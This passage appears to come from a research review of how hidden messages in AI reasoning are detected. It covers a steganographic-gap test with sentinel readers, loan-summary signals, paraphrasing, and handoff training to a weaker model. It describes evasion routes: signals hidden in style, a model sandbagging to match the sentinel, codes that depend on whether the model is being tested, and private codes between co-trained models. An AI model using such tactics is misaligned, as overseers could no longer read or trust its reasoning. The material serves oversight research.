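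The tone experiment also raises the question of whether the 28-point gap for the slant signal came from the sentinel's training. The slanted summaries also favoured the applicants who should be accepted, but the sentinel scored only 72% on them, perhaps because it had learned from ordinary summaries to look mainly at the finances. In the tone experiment, a model without such training used the tone successfully. The slant may have been harder to read because it covered only education and occupation, but testing an untrained model on those summaries would still be useful. If it scored close to 100%, the slant would count as an open signal and the reported gap would be an effect of the sentinel's training.

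### Choosing the right question

The gap depends on what the tester asks the two readers. Anwar and colleagues took reasoning about exam questions and applied a cipher that changed the letters but not the numbers. The gap was only about 3 points when the readers had to find the answer, because the numbers were enough, but it was 37 points when they had to say whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated.

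Whatever finite list of questions a tester uses, a hidden message can be unrelated to all of them, and the gap will then be zero for each. For example, a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a summary would not help anyone decide on a loan. Anwar and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage, since a tester usually cares about messages that affect some decision. It is a weakness when the tester doesn't know which decision to worry about.

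The readers also need the information they would have in real use. Suppose a hidden mark means "approve" on even dates and "refuse" on odd ones, and the test leaves out the date. The mark is useless even to the receiver, so there is no gap. In real use, the receiver knows the date and could read the mark perfectly. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases can always be constructed, and point out that the missing information could be whether the model is being tested.

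A model could also close the gap by deliberately doing only about as well as the sentinel, since ignoring its reasoning completely would look suspicious. Anwar and colleagues suggest making this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels, but a capable model might still guess roughly how well an ordinary reader would do.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence against paraphrasing is limited because they planted only one simple signal in each summary. A signal that arises during reinforcement learning might be less consistent and easier for a paraphraser to disrupt. Real signals could also combine several features, which might make them harder to remove.

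Defenders of paraphrasing can add that a loan summary gives its writer unusual freedom over what to emphasize. The writer can stress an applicant's long career or express concern about her expenses, and both may be accurate. A mathematical derivation allows fewer such choices, such as which method to try first. The loan signal also had to convey only one bit, the applicant's nationality, so its survival is compatible with the very low capacity that Roger and Greenblatt measured in 2023.

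*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* supports this defence, since models learned to hide messages much more easily than to hide reasoning. The loan results are therefore most relevant to one-bit decisions and less so to long hidden reasoning.

### Handing the reasoning to a weaker model

A related test checks whether a weaker model can take over a stronger model's reasoning. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) call a solution robust to handoff if a weaker model can continue it at random points without making the solution fail. They treat this as a practical definition of intelligibility. The weaker model has to write part of the solution, whereas the second reader in the steganographic gap uses a finished text to make a decision.

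One training method uses this idea. A senior model and a junior model write a solution together, with a coin toss before each word deciding which of them writes it. If the final answer is right, training makes the senior model more likely to write the whole solution. The junior model doesn't change.

The senior model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained on grade-school maths problems. It solved 39% of new problems and used a special notation for calculations in 99% of its answers. The junior model was a general version of the same model, which solved 24% and did not use the notation. These are small, old models, chosen because the difference between them is easy to observe.

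The senior model stopped using the notation entirely within 20 training updates, when it could still solve 33% of the problems on its own. When West and colleagues instead trained it on its own solutions, its use of the notation stayed at 99%, so ordinary reinforcement learning did not explain the change. Accuracy also fell in that control, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that the training method rather than the handoffs caused much of the loss.

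In other runs, the junior model worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior model switched from English to the junior's language within 50 to 80 updates and remained more accurate than the junior.

Part of this adaptation may have been imitation. The training rewarded the senior model for every word in a successful solution, including those the junior had written. A version that gave the junior's words less weight and also learned from failed solutions eliminated the notation too, and lost much less accuracy. It still gave those words some weight, so some imitation remains possible.

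Handoffs to a weaker model would probably reveal a code that the stronger model needed at every step, since the weaker model could neither read nor continue it. They could easily miss the signals in the loan summaries, because a weaker model can continue a summary without noticing that the style of the headings means anything, and the stronger model may still be able to read from the finished text which applicants to reject. A failed handoff also doesn't prove that there is a hidden code, because the next step may be too hard for the weaker model.

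Training with random handoffs might still discourage fragile codes, because the junior model's words would interrupt them. West and colleagues did not test this, since the notation and languages in their experiments were not hidden. They also warn that two models trained together could develop a private code, as CycleGAN's generators did, and recommend keeping the models anchored to ordinary language.
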